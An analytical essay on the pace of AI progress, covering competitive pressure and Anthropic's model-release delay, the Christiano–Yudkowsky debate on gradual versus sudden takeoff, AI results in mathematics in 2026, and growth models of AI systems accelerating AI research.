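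A rough calculation shows how a six-week delay can set progress back by only a few days. If the new model would have made research 6% faster than the current one does, having it 42 days later loses 0.06 × 42, or about 2.5 days of progress. If it would have made research 50% faster, the loss would be three weeks. (The group's own model is more detailed.) The estimate therefore depends heavily on how much each new model speeds up research, and on Anthropic keeping the rest of its research going. Lifland describes the modelled case as a delay to pretraining alone, so moving staff could slow progress further.

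Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. The same group estimates that doing this throughout the period when AI takes over AI research would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the group's model and finds that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. A short wait repeated for every model slows progress more than one long delay, because researchers always have to work with a slightly older model.

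The delay is weak evidence against competitive pressure because Anthropic gave up perhaps six weeks of sales from a future model but only a few days of progress. A reader of StanislavKrym's post also asked whether the company would have spent those weeks on later training anyway, which outsiders can't check. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news.

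The waiting period is a better indicator of competitive pressure. Amodei wants the law to make all frontier companies wait 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has accepted only 14 days on its own. If fear of losing ground to rivals explains most of that difference, competition still prevents most of the caution the company says it wants.

### Smooth progress or sudden leaps

Competition can make progress smoother because companies don't wait for a large improvement before they release a model. Suppose the best models gain 14 ECI points a year. If a single company made them all and released one every six months, each would add 7 points. If four equally good companies each released a model every six months, evenly spaced, a new record would come about every six and a half weeks and add less than 2 points. Mythos Preview is consistent with this, because it was much further above Anthropic's own trend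 than above the industry's.

This works only if companies release what they have. A company that keeps its best model private for six months, for fear of misuse or distillation, can surprise outsiders with a 7-point gain even if its internal progress was steady. Mythos Preview's six weeks of internal use before its announcement were a mild case of this. Secrecy also makes real leads larger, because rivals can't copy a method they don't know about.

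Large bets have a similar effect. A company that is behind may gain little from small improvements that its rivals will soon match, so it may prefer to risk its budget on one very large training run or an untested method. Even if most of these bets failed, the industry's best score could still jump whenever one succeeded.

An agreement to slow down could also produce a jump. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, consider a rule that stops companies from training models with lower pretraining loss. Researchers would keep finding better methods, and the unused improvements would build up as an overhang. A company that broke the rule could then apply them all at once and return close to the old trend, and its rivals would have a strong reason to follow immediately. Larsen and colleagues still favour the rule, because the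 time gained first may be worth more than the time lost later.

### Separating competition from costs and demand

The effect of competition on spending is hard to isolate because even a company with no rivals would build data centres to meet growing demand. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that compute is rapidly getting cheaper but usage is growing faster, so total spending keeps rising. The largest data-centre companies expected to invest nearly $700 billion in 2026 and still could not meet all the demand.

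The three explanations differ in what they predict for spending on research when only one thing changes:

| Change | If competition drives spending | If falling costs drive it | If customer demand drives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A close rival slows down | Falls | Stays the same | Stays the same or rises as customers switch |
| Computation stops getting cheaper | Changes little | Grows more slowly | Changes little |
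| Customers spend less on AI | Continues, even at a loss | Changes little | Falls |

R1 was a poor test of competition's effect because it was both a new rival and a sign of falling costs. Anthropic's accounts suggest that customer demand now pays for much of the growth, but customers chose Claude partly because it was better than the alternatives, which required heavy spending on research. Competition probably explains more of the spending in 2025, when Anthropic's compute cost more than its entire revenue, though investors may have been expecting the demand that arrived in 2026.

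The next few months will offer a better test of whether the pressure comes mainly from rivals. If it does, Anthropic's delay should slightly ease the pressure on OpenAI and Google, unless they see it as a chance to pull ahead. To check, outsiders would need to know how those companies divide their chips, which none of them regularly publishes. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies disclose this every two weeks, with separate figures for capabilities research, other research, customers, misuse filters and idle chips. These figures would also help show whether a company sped up capabilities research by investing in more chips or by taking chips away from safety work.

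## Research incentives and the argument for gradual progress

Competition affects how much companies spend on research, but researchers choose what to try, based partly on what earns them pay and reputation. These incentives affect whether progress comes in small steps or large ones. In the essay *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argues that so many people will be looking for valuable improvements that an only slightly worse AI system will come before a great one. Eliezer Yudkowsky is the best-known critic of this argument, and the two debated it at length in 2021.

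### What earns researchers credit

Academic researchers need publications, and the simplest way to show that a method works is to beat the best published score on a benchmark. In November 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed machine translation as an example. Yudkowsky guessed that perhaps 300 programmers worked on it worldwide. He thought most of them were applying known techniques to new languages or making a small change to beat the record by 1.2% and get a publication.

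Researchers in companies advance their careers by improving products. A change that helps the next model is easier to defend to a manager than one that might help in five years. Gains on tasks that a computer can grade are also easier to demonstrate than gains in judgment.

Suppose a researcher can choose between two projects. One has a 70% chance of making training 5% more efficient, and the other has a 5% chance of making it ten times as efficient. On a log scale, the risky project's expected gain is more than three times as large. But the safe project is 14 times as likely to produce something publishable, so a researcher who needs a result this year will probably choose it. If most researchers choose this way, progress comes in small steps and some large ideas go untested.

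Researchers also crowd into approaches that suit the available tools. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Sara Hooker (2020) argued that an idea can win because it fits existing chips and software, even if another idea is better. Poor fit with the available hardware held back neural networks for decades. Researchers knew how to train them by the 1980s, but they became dominant only after 2012, when people trained them on graphics chips designed for video games. In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Joel Klinger and colleagues (2020) found that the range of topics in AI papers had stopped widening, and that research involving companies was narrower and more influential than purely academic work.

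Crowding makes progress along the main path more predictable, because many people test every obvious next step. It also makes each step harder. Nick Bloom and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, divide growth into two factors:

$$\text{growth rate} = \text{research productivity} \times \text{number of researchers}$$

The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades, but by the 2010s, keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If AI research works the same way, a steady rate of progress would slow if research effort stopped growing.

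### Fixing the commonest failures first

METR's time horizon has also grown at a fairly steady exponential rate, although nobody planned it. A simple model shows how ordinary decisions about what to fix next could produce such steady growth.

Rank the ways in which an AI system can fail from the most to the least common, and suppose each type of failure is *r* times as common as the one before it, with *r* below 1. The commonest type occurs *f* times per hour of work, measured in human time. Once developers have fixed the first *s* types, the remaining failures have a total rate of

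$$\lambda = f r^s\,(1 + r + r^2 + \dots) = \frac{f r^s}{1-r}$$

If failures strike at random at this rate, the system completes a task of length *t* with probability $e^{-\lambda t}$. Its 50% time horizon is therefore

$$H = \frac{\ln 2}{\lambda} = \frac{(1-r)\ln 2}{f}\, r^{-s}$$

If each release fixes *n* more types, each one multiplies the horizon by the same factor, $r^{-n}$. For example, with *r* = 0.9 and *n* = 7, the horizon slightly more than doubles with each release. A system that fails once every two hours has a horizon of 1.4 hours, and the next three releases reach 2.9, 6.1 and 12.7 hours.

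Developers have good reason to fix common failures first. Fixing a failure that occurs once in a hundred hours barely helps a system that fails every two hours for other reasons, so developers leave rare failures until they are the main obstacle.

In this model, progress speeds up if releases come more often, if developers fix more failures per release, or if each fix prevents more kinds of failure. Reinforcement learning may have increased the number of fixes per release by giving developers a standard way to fix any failure that a computer can detect. Going from 7 fixes per release to 14 would make the trend faster, turning a doubling with each release into a quadrupling.

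However, the steady exponential follows from the assumption that failures become rarer by a constant factor. If the *i*-th type were instead 1/*i*² times as common as the first, the remaining rate after *s* fixes would be roughly *f*/*s*, so the horizon would grow only in proportion to *s*. Each release would then add about the same number of hours, and a steady exponential would require rapidly growing effort, as in Bloom and colleagues' account of chips. METR's data also don't fit a constant failure rate exactly, because 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for models.

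### Christiano's argument

The failure-fixing model assumes that no single discovery removes most of the failures at once. Christiano's essay offers a reason to expect this, which has three premises:

1. If a capability would be very valuable, many people will work on it well before anyone achieves it.
2. When many people work on a capability, they build weak and expensive versions before strong ones.
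3. A system slightly worse than a great one is almost as useful.

It follows that slightly worse systems will already have changed the world by the time a great system arrives. Christiano gives the example of an investor who can raise the money to train an AI system capable of taking over the world. Six months earlier, someone could have raised half as much to train a system that could transform the world but not take it over, and would have made enormous profits in the meantime.

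This is an argument against a jump, but it leaves room for very fast progress. Christiano defines slow takeoff as world output doubling over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Even a four-year doubling would be much faster than growth in 2021, which was 3% to 4% a year. In a September 2021 discussion with Yudkowsky, who had written a response to each section of the essay, Christiano said that AI might double the speed of AI research, then double it again after another six months, and again three months later.

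*Takeoff Speeds* revived an older dispute. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* traces some of its arguments to the economist Robin Hanson, who had debated Yudkowsky in 2008. Yudkowsky's main complaint, then and later, was that people who hold the gradual view treat smooth progress as the default and ask only their opponents for evidence.

### Neglected ideas

Yudkowsky doubts that people will have found and funded the right approach in advance. Christiano's argument for gradual progress requires that nobody can spend $1 billion on the key path to powerful AI before anyone else has spent $100 million on it. Yudkowsky thinks this describes the chip industry, where many competitors contribute small improvements, but not most great inventions. The Wright brothers spent little compared with everyone else working on transport. DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo came from a team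 of about 15 people, and no other team of that size with access to a large company's chips was attempting the same thing.

Christiano's reply depends on how crowded a field is. When he and Yudkowsky returned to this point later in the 2021 discussion, he said that small ideas rarely have big effects without much further work, especially where many people have already looked. On this view, AlphaGo was a special case because earlier Go programs came from individual programmers and small groups. Christiano expected far more investment in AI by the time it could transform the economy, though a sudden rise from $100 billion of research in total to $1 trillion in one year would make a jump more likely.

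Rob Bensinger, who worked with Yudkowsky, raised a further objection in a discussion among Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky. He argued that the number of people looking for a much better algorithm doesn't affect whether one exists.

But the number of researchers does affect how long the algorithm stays undiscovered. If each research group has a 5% chance of finding it in a given year, a single group will take 20 years on average, while 20 independent groups have a 64% chance of finding it within one year. This assumes that the groups search in different places. Work by Hooker and by Klinger and colleagues suggests that they often don't, so a field can have many researchers and still neglect an idea.

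A new program called EfficientZero, which had learned to play Atari video games from about two hours of play, provided a small test of Christiano's view during the November debate. Yudkowsky at first thought it might refute that view, because DeepMind had worked on Atari games for years. By one estimate, the gain over DeepMind's earlier program, MuZero, was about fourfold, and Christiano guessed that the two previous years had brought gains of fourfold and twofold. DeepMind published a similar method almost immediately, and Yudkowsky conceded the point.

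EfficientZero also shows how researchers can overlook a useful idea when they are rewarded for pursuing a different goal. According to a friend of one participant, DeepMind had already tried the central technique, but at a time when its researchers weren't trying to learn from little data. The technique didn't improve what they were measuring, so they ignored it for a while.

There is no agreed way to decide which field a discovery belongs to. The airplane could be assigned to aircraft, which was a neglected field in 1903, or to transport, which was not. If people can choose the field after an invention, they can always say that a surprising success came from an uncrowded one. The premise is useful for prediction only if someone defines the field and counts the people in it beforehand.

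### Thresholds

Yudkowsky accepts that weaker versions usually come first, but argues that they may come only days or hours before. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. Its behaviour depended on *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produced by causing fissions. After *m* generations, the number of neutrons is

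$$N_m = N_0\,k^m$$

In two reactors of almost identical design, a million neutrons would fall to about 45 after 10,000 generations if *k* were 0.999, but grow to about 22 billion if *k* were 1.001. Fermi could control the pile because he had calculated that it would pass *k* = 1 between its 56th and 57th layers of uranium. At a *k* of 1.0006, the neutron level doubled every two minutes. It would have doubled every tenth of a second if a few of the neutrons had not appeared after a delay.

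Yudkowsky uses the reactor to illustrate a threshold, not to show that AI has one. AI would cross such a threshold if each improvement helped produce more than an equal amount of further improvement. The step from a mediocre self-improving system to a great one might then take a month or less.

Christiano answers that a system able to transform itself in a day would have had a predecessor, years earlier, that could do the same in a month and would already have started the process. This argument is persuasive if *k* rises slowly and improvement cycles are long, since the early growth would be visible for years. It is much weaker if cycles are short, because growth could then become fast soon after *k* passes 1.

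Even so, the reactor's neutron level grew smoothly. Because the growth compounded, observers who checked only once an hour would have called it a jump.

Other thresholds come from regulation and habit rather than the technology. Yudkowsky points out that designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day saves almost no time when approval takes far longer. If these barriers block modest improvements, weaker AI systems may have little effect on the economy and earn too little to attract the investment Christiano expects. The next system could then have a sudden effect because it can get around the barriers. Most software faces fewer such barriers, and AI companies now earn billions from it, which counts against this objection.

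### Humans and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky's favourite evidence that a slightly worse system can be much less useful comes from evolution. He says chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's technology but less than 10% of humanity's impact on the world. The 2013 report adds that the change from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the change from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so large gains did not require exponentially more evolution.

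General intelligence may also take a long time to become profitable. Yudkowsky imagines an investor who wants faster animals. Until very recently, this investor would have copied falcons and ignored humans, because humans could not travel faster than a cheetah until they were clever enough to build machines. Similarly, AI companies might invest heavily in specialised products while the approach that leads to general intelligence looks unprofitable.

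Christiano replies that evolution selected for survival and reproduction, not for skill at science or technology, so those abilities could change abruptly. AI developers do want useful systems, and will accept a slower or more expensive design if it makes a system more general. They should therefore build something like a useful chimpanzee long before something like a human. Christiano also expects weaker AI to prove its value early by speeding up research, which has no equivalent in the cheetah story.

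This weakens the analogy but does not refute it. Yudkowsky answers that evolution still found a small design change with enormous consequences, so such changes exist. When he announced the 2013 report, he suggested that human ancestors' brains grew because better wiring made extra brain tissue more worthwhile. The scale-dependent algorithms described earlier similarly make extra computing power more valuable.

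*Continuing the takeoffs debate* criticises Christiano's reply, but its author moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff. The arguments are speculative and cover a small part of what matters. The human advantage may also come partly from language, which lets people build on each other's discoveries. In that case, the comparison with chimpanzees is weaker evidence of what a small change in an individual mind can do.

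### Grace's review

For AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, Katja Grace reviewed eleven arguments in 2018 for expecting a jump near artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. Large jumps, measured in years of earlier progress, are rare in other technologies, and Grace found no convincing reason to expect AI to be different. The review covers the arguments from human evolution, and these are some of the others:

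| Reason to expect a jump | Grace's reply |
|---|---|
| AI that improves AI creates a feedback loop | Feedback loops are common, but very few become fast and lasting enough to dominate |
| Intelligence may depend on one simple algorithm | People have invented many simple things, and large jumps are still rare |
| The owner of one AGI system can quickly run many copies | All software is easy to copy, and the copies usually replace something slightly worse |
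| A system that matches people at their best skills will far exceed them at others | People can use partial tools first, as drivers already use computer navigation |
| A system slightly better than people is worth far more than one slightly worse | People vary widely in ability, so AI overtakes them at different times on different tasks |

Even if payoffs rise sharply at a threshold, value for money need not jump. Suppose a gun is worth a hundred times as much once its bullets exceed 500 metres a second. Gunmakers will then spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed. Bullet speed may jump, but the better gun also costs far more. Grace suggests that nuclear weapons followed this pattern, with a jump in explosive power per kilogram but perhaps none in cost-effectiveness. The argument requires people to know about the threshold in advance, which Yudkowsky doubts.

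Grace also said that a substantial jump in recent AI progress would be evidence that a future jump is more likely, if it occurred on a measure that people had already worked hard to improve.

### The transformer

The transformer is a natural candidate for such a jump, since almost every leading language model depends on it. Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google introduced it in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) as a system for machine translation, a field where large companies had already invested heavily.

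Christiano expects a modest first improvement, with weaker versions of the idea already in use. Yudkowsky considers that possible, but also allows for a large leap from an unexpected source.

The transformer at first improved machine translation only modestly. It scored 28.4 on a standard English–German test, about two points above the best earlier system. The best published scores had been about 23 in 2015 and 26 in 2016, so the gain was no larger than the previous year's. Christiano said in 2021 that transformers were barely visible on a graph of translation quality over time. Earlier translation systems had already added attention, the transformer's central mechanism, to older networks.

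Yudkowsky replied that a discovery can matter enormously without producing a leap on existing tests. This also fits the transformer, whose advantage over older networks grew over years as developers trained larger models. The transformer supports Yudkowsky's view that a single idea can be decisive. But because its benefits arrived slowly and rivals had time to adopt it, it also supports Christiano's view that even important ideas change what AI can do gradually.

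### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics is a harder case for the gradual view. People have worked on its famous problems for decades. A proof is also much easier to check than to find, which makes mathematics well suited to reinforcement learning.

According to Retraction Watch, on 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 problems. Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The Xena Project found that about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check. OpenAI withdrew three of the papers the day after posting them because of a sign error.

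*The Mathocalypse* (Scott Aaronson, 2026) describes a proof, released the same day, of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can solve approximately. In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P versus NP that had been open since the late 1970s. AI also helped prove the Riemann hypothesis that month.

The two views should have led to different expectations:

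| | Gradual view | Sudden view | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier systems | Solve progressively harder problems | Show little sign of what is coming | AI reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024 and gold in 2025 |
| Developers | Several large companies, close together | One team with a neglected idea | OpenAI released the most results, but Anthropic was first with VP ≠ VNP |
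| Open problems | Fall gradually, easiest first | Fall in large numbers, including famous ones | One release covered 372 problems, and several famous ones fell within two months |

The first two rows support Christiano's view and the last supports Yudkowsky's. They can be reconciled if ability rose fairly steadily but results did not. Open problems are ones that people have failed to solve, so a model can improve a great deal at mathematics before it solves any. On the curve used for the Epoch Capabilities Index, with a slope of 1, a model 6 units below the difficulty of 4,000 equally hard problems would solve about 10 of them. A model 4 units below would solve 72, and a model 2 units below would solve 477. Each 2-unit gain in ability multiplies the number of solutions by about seven.

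OpenAI also published everything on one day, from a model that outsiders had not seen. Smaller releases over several months would have looked more gradual.

That explanation works less well for matrix multiplication, where progress can be measured continuously. The exponent measures how quickly the work grows with the size of the matrices, so lower is better. Between 1990 and 2024, mathematicians lowered the best known exponent by about 0.004, to 2.371. In October 2026, OpenAI published a method that lowered it to 2.25, as Andreas Maier (2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. That is about 29 times the improvement from 1990 to 2024, or roughly a thousand years of progress at the old rate.

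This comes close to the evidence Grace asked for, since specialists had worked on the exponent for more than half a century. Christiano could reply that the exponent has little commercial value, because methods with a low exponent are often too slow for matrices of practical size. Weaker AI systems had also made progress earlier, when Google DeepMind's AlphaTensor in 2022 and AlphaEvolve in 2025 found ways to multiply certain small matrices with slightly fewer multiplications. But nobody could have extrapolated from those results to an exponent of 2.25.

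Progress elsewhere in mathematics came in smaller steps. The record for the rank of an elliptic curve, a measure of how rich its rational solutions are, rose from at least 28 in 2006 to at least 29 in 2024. According to Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits*, AI-assisted searches raised it to at least 32 between August and November 2026. This was much faster than before, but it came from searching harder with a technique from 2006.

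Christiano and Yudkowsky made a public bet about an easier form of mathematics, the problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano gave AI less than an 8% chance of winning gold by 2025, while Yudkowsky gave it more than 16%. Yudkowsky won the bet. Christiano had said in advance that losing might raise his probability of a hard takeoff, a very abrupt transition to powerful AI, from 30% to 50%.

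The bet is nevertheless weak evidence, because Yudkowsky gave the outcome only about twice the probability that Christiano did. Christiano had also warned that it would reveal little about crowded fields, because few people had then invested in AI for proving theorems. That caveat was reasonable in 2022, but it applies much less to the results of 2026, when the largest AI companies were competing to solve mathematical problems.

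Mathematics therefore provides the strongest evidence against the idea that small improvements in a system bring small improvements in results. It is still unclear whether ability itself jumped. OpenAI could help settle this by giving its earlier models the same 4,000 problems and publishing how many each one solves.

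## AI systems that speed up AI research

An AI system that finds better training methods might produce a better model, which a better theorem prover doesn't do by itself. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good considered an extreme case, an ultraintelligent machine that surpasses any person at every intellectual task. Because designing machines is an intellectual task, it could design a machine better than itself, which could then design a better one still. Good thought "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion".

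*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) quotes this passage and argues that the explosion may not follow. Even if machines do all the work, progress can slow down if each improvement is harder to find than the last, or if research needs something machines can't supply. The paper looks for the conditions under which AI progress keeps speeding up with no growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs.

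Today's systems are well short of Good's machine. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that the company delegates a growing share of its AI development to AI, but that no system can yet design and develop its own successor, and that this outcome is not inevitable. AI can speed up its own development before then, because a tool that does only part of the research still helps researchers build the next tool sooner.

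### The growth equation

Let *A* be software efficiency, the amount of useful work that AI systems get out of a given set of chips. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, use a growth equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta\, I^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

The left side is the growth rate of efficiency. *I* is research input and θ is a constant. The exponent β describes how much harder new gains become as efficiency rises, and λ describes how well research runs in parallel. If λ is 0.5, ten times as many researchers make progress only 3.2 times as fast, because they duplicate one another's work.

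Research input comes from labour *L* and experiment compute *E*. The simplest way to combine them is

$$I = L^{a} E^{1-a}$$

where *a* is the weight of labour. If labour and compute matter equally, *a* is 0.5, and quadrupling labour alone doubles research input.

For efficiency to grow at a steady rate, $I^{\lambda}$ has to rise as fast as $A^{\beta}$. Each doubling of research input then brings λ/β doublings of efficiency. Economists call this ratio *r*, the returns to research.

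Now suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed set of chips. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. If experiments also need half as much compute, the chips can run twice as many of those too. Research input then grows in proportion to efficiency, and the equation becomes

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

The growth rate keeps rising if λ is greater than β, which means *r* is greater than 1. So software progress keeps accelerating on fixed hardware if doubling research input more than doubles software efficiency.

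The condition is stricter if experiments keep needing as much compute as before. Then only labour grows with efficiency, so *r* has to exceed 1/*a*, which is 2 when labour and compute matter equally. Much of the debate over bottlenecks is about which of the two cases is closer to the truth.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, illustrate the condition with an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double efficiency, after which the same chips run two AI researchers, then four:

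| | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Papers needed, if each doubling takes three times as many | 2 | 6 | 18 |
| Months needed | 2 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Papers needed, if each doubling takes 1.5 times as many | 2 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Months needed | 2 | 1.5 | 1.1 |

With the slower rise in difficulty, the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months. Physical limits would eventually stop this, but nobody knows how far above today's systems those limits are.

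Each doubling of efficiency takes $2^{1/r-1}$ times as long as the one before. Suppose the first takes a month. If *r* is 3, the next three take 19, 12 and 7.6 days. A loop can still bring a year of very fast progress when each doubling takes longer than the last. If *r* is 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so efficiency rises about 30-fold in less than a year, which Eth and Davidson consider roughly comparable to recent progress from software and hardware together.

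### Estimates of the returns to research

Eth and Davidson take most of their evidence from Erdil and colleagues, who estimated *r* for several kinds of software:

| Field | Central estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 (90% range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, measured by the data needed | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logical puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 |
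| Linear programming, a standard optimisation method | 1.1 |

Image recognition is the closest of these to today's language models. Eth and Davidson then raise the estimate of *r* to a range of about 1 to 4, because these figures leave out gains from later training and from new abilities, each of which might double *r*. But researchers made all the measured progress while their computing power was growing, and some of it may have depended on that growth. For fixed hardware, Eth and Davidson lower the range to between 0.5 and 2 and estimate a 30% to 60% chance that progress would compound.

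The adjustments are judgments, and they move the estimate by more than the gap between 1.4 and the threshold. The measurements have problems too. Erdil and colleagues warn that counting researchers leaves out experiment compute. Suppose efficiency doubled seven times while the number of researchers doubled five times, which gives an *r* of 1.4. If experiment compute doubled ten times over the same period and mattered as much as labour, total research input doubled 7.5 times, and *r* falls to 0.93.

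It is also unclear whose work to count as research input. For chess programs, an analyst could count only the few people working on the best engines or everyone who works on game-playing software. The smaller group usually starts from a lower base and grows faster, which makes the returns look lower. Erdil and colleagues found that often no measure of research input fits the data significantly better than assuming research input has no effect. We can't determine from historical data of this kind whether the true value is above or below 1.

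Cunningham and colleagues avoid some of these problems by estimating the loop from current AI tools. In their model, progress sustains its own acceleration if each additional ECI point makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate the actual figure at about 9% since coding agents appeared, based on reports of how much AI helps engineers. At 14 points a year, a 9% gain per point makes research 3.3 times as productive after a year, while a 15% gain makes it seven times as productive. On this estimate, the loop was still too weak to sustain itself in September 2026, but the gain per point had recently been rising. They call the calculation back-of-the-envelope, and it depends mostly on a single reported figure for engineers.

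### The labour uplift behind a doubling

In November 2026, after METR's assessment found that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast in the past year as in the year before, Cotra worked out how many times faster the company's researchers would have to be working to cause this. This factor, called the labour uplift, would have to be much larger than two because labour is only one input to algorithms, and algorithms are only one input to capability.

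Start with the split between algorithms and training compute. If algorithms supplied a share *s* of the old growth in effective compute, and training compute keeps growing as before, then algorithmic progress has to speed up by a factor of

$$k = 1 + \frac{1}{s}$$

for the total to double. If algorithms supplied half the growth, *k* is 3. If they supplied two thirds, it is 2.5. Cotra's range is 2.5 to 3, widened to between 2 and 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share in it are both uncertain.

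Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter about equally for algorithmic progress, and that AI has sped up only the labour. The rate of progress is then proportional to the square root of labour, so speeding it up by a factor of $k$ requires a labour uplift of $k^2$, which is between 4 and 9.

Ideas get harder to find, and faster progress uses up the easy ones sooner. Before AI helped much, growth in staff and chips made up for this. The human workforce still grows at about its old rate, so the uplift from AI has to keep rising just to maintain the faster pace. Cotra guesses that this brings the required uplift to about 10.

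The growth equation shows how large this last correction can be. Suppose *r* is 1.4, λ is 1, and better algorithms tripled efficiency every year until AI doubled that pace. The uplift needed is then 4 at the start, about 9 after six months, and about 19 after a year. If AI has instead tripled the pace, the uplift needed starts at 9 and passes 40 within six months.

The result depends just as much on the weight of labour:

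| Weight of labour | Uplift needed if algorithms progress twice as fast | Uplift needed if they progress three times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Two thirds | 2.8 | 5.2 |
| One half | 4 | 9 |
| One third | 8 | 27 |

Cotra notes that a tenfold uplift agrees surprisingly well with informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who say that internal models speed them up about 12 times. I would give this agreement little weight, because reasonable assumptions produce uplifts from 3 times to more than 40 times, so some version of the calculation would have matched almost any report. The staff's figure also relies on a guess about how long their work would have taken without AI.

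A tenfold uplift is a very strong claim. Cotra compares it to a researcher who thinks, reads and types ten times as fast, and so lives through ten days for every day that passes outside. This researcher would get more done than a team of ten, because ten people get in each other's way. Probably no amount of hiring could have sped up Anthropic's research this much. Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, though whether it compounds is a separate question from how large the uplift is now.

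### Three places where the loop could fail

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, keeps those questions apart. Davidson sees the assessment as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. The argument divides the feedback loop into three stages:

1. More capable models supply more research labour.
2. More labour raises total research effort, which also includes experiments.
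3. More research effort produces more capable models.

The strength of the loop is the product of the figures for its three stages. If each doubling of software brings 1.6 doublings of labour, each doubling of labour brings 0.5 doublings of total effort, and each doubling of effort brings 1.2 doublings of software, the product is 0.96 and progress gradually slows. If the middle figure is 0.6 instead, the product is 1.15 and progress compounds, so a modest error in estimating any stage can reverse the forecast.

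Davidson now thinks the step from capability to labour is much stronger than before, because a moderate rise in ECI brought a large increase in useful labour. The step from effort to capability looks slightly stronger, since part of the recent speed-up came from reinforcement learning making progress easier rather than from extra effort. If AI did not cause the recent speed-up, the speed-up is instead evidence that the step from effort to capability is stronger, because the same effort produced faster progress.

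Davidson thinks the loop is most likely to fail at the step from labour to total effort. Compute for experiments hasn't run short yet, but it may later. Algorithms may also depend on scale, so researchers who can't train larger models may run out of good ideas for models of a given size. METR said it foresaw no bottlenecks, which somewhat weakens this concern. Davidson concludes that AI progress may or may not keep accelerating, but expects full automation to make it two or three times faster even if it doesn't.

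### Chips and training time

How far extra labour can make up for scarce chips depends on what economists call the elasticity of substitution, σ. With equal weights, research input becomes

$$I = \left(\tfrac12 L^{\rho} + \tfrac12 E^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \quad \rho = 1 - \frac{1}{\sigma}$$

When σ is close to 1, this is the formula that Cotra used. When σ is close to 0, research needs labour and compute in fixed proportions, like drivers and buses. With experiment compute held constant, the gain in research input is:

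| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | No limit |

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) used data on AI companies to estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, and got opposite results with two models. The baseline model suggested that labour can easily replace compute. The alternative model, which accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, put σ at about 0, which would mean that labour can barely replace compute. The data on compute and wages were limited, and the researchers hope to run randomised trials to get a better estimate.

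Davidson argues that Anthropic's faster progress rules out the strictest bottleneck views. If σ were near 0, extra labour would have achieved almost nothing while compute grew at its usual rate. That seems right if AI labour did cause the speed-up. But the table shows why progress could still hit a limit later. At a σ of 0.5, labour can at most double research input, so a company that had already got a 1.8-fold gain could gain very little more. Its early results could look much like those of a company where σ is 1.

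Eth and Davidson give several reasons to expect AI researchers to get around a shortage of chips. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for an experiment of a given size. Researchers can also test ideas on small models and extrapolate the results to larger ones, as OpenAI did for GPT-4. Plentiful AI labour could find bugs before an experiment starts, choose experiments more carefully and stop each one as soon as its result is clear. Some improvements, such as better prompts and scaffolds, need few large experiments.

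These replies are strongest if researchers can keep learning from small experiments. If the best models keep growing more capable and researchers can learn only from experiments on models near that level, each useful experiment will still need a lot of compute, however efficient algorithms become. The evidence on scale-dependent algorithms makes this a serious concern.

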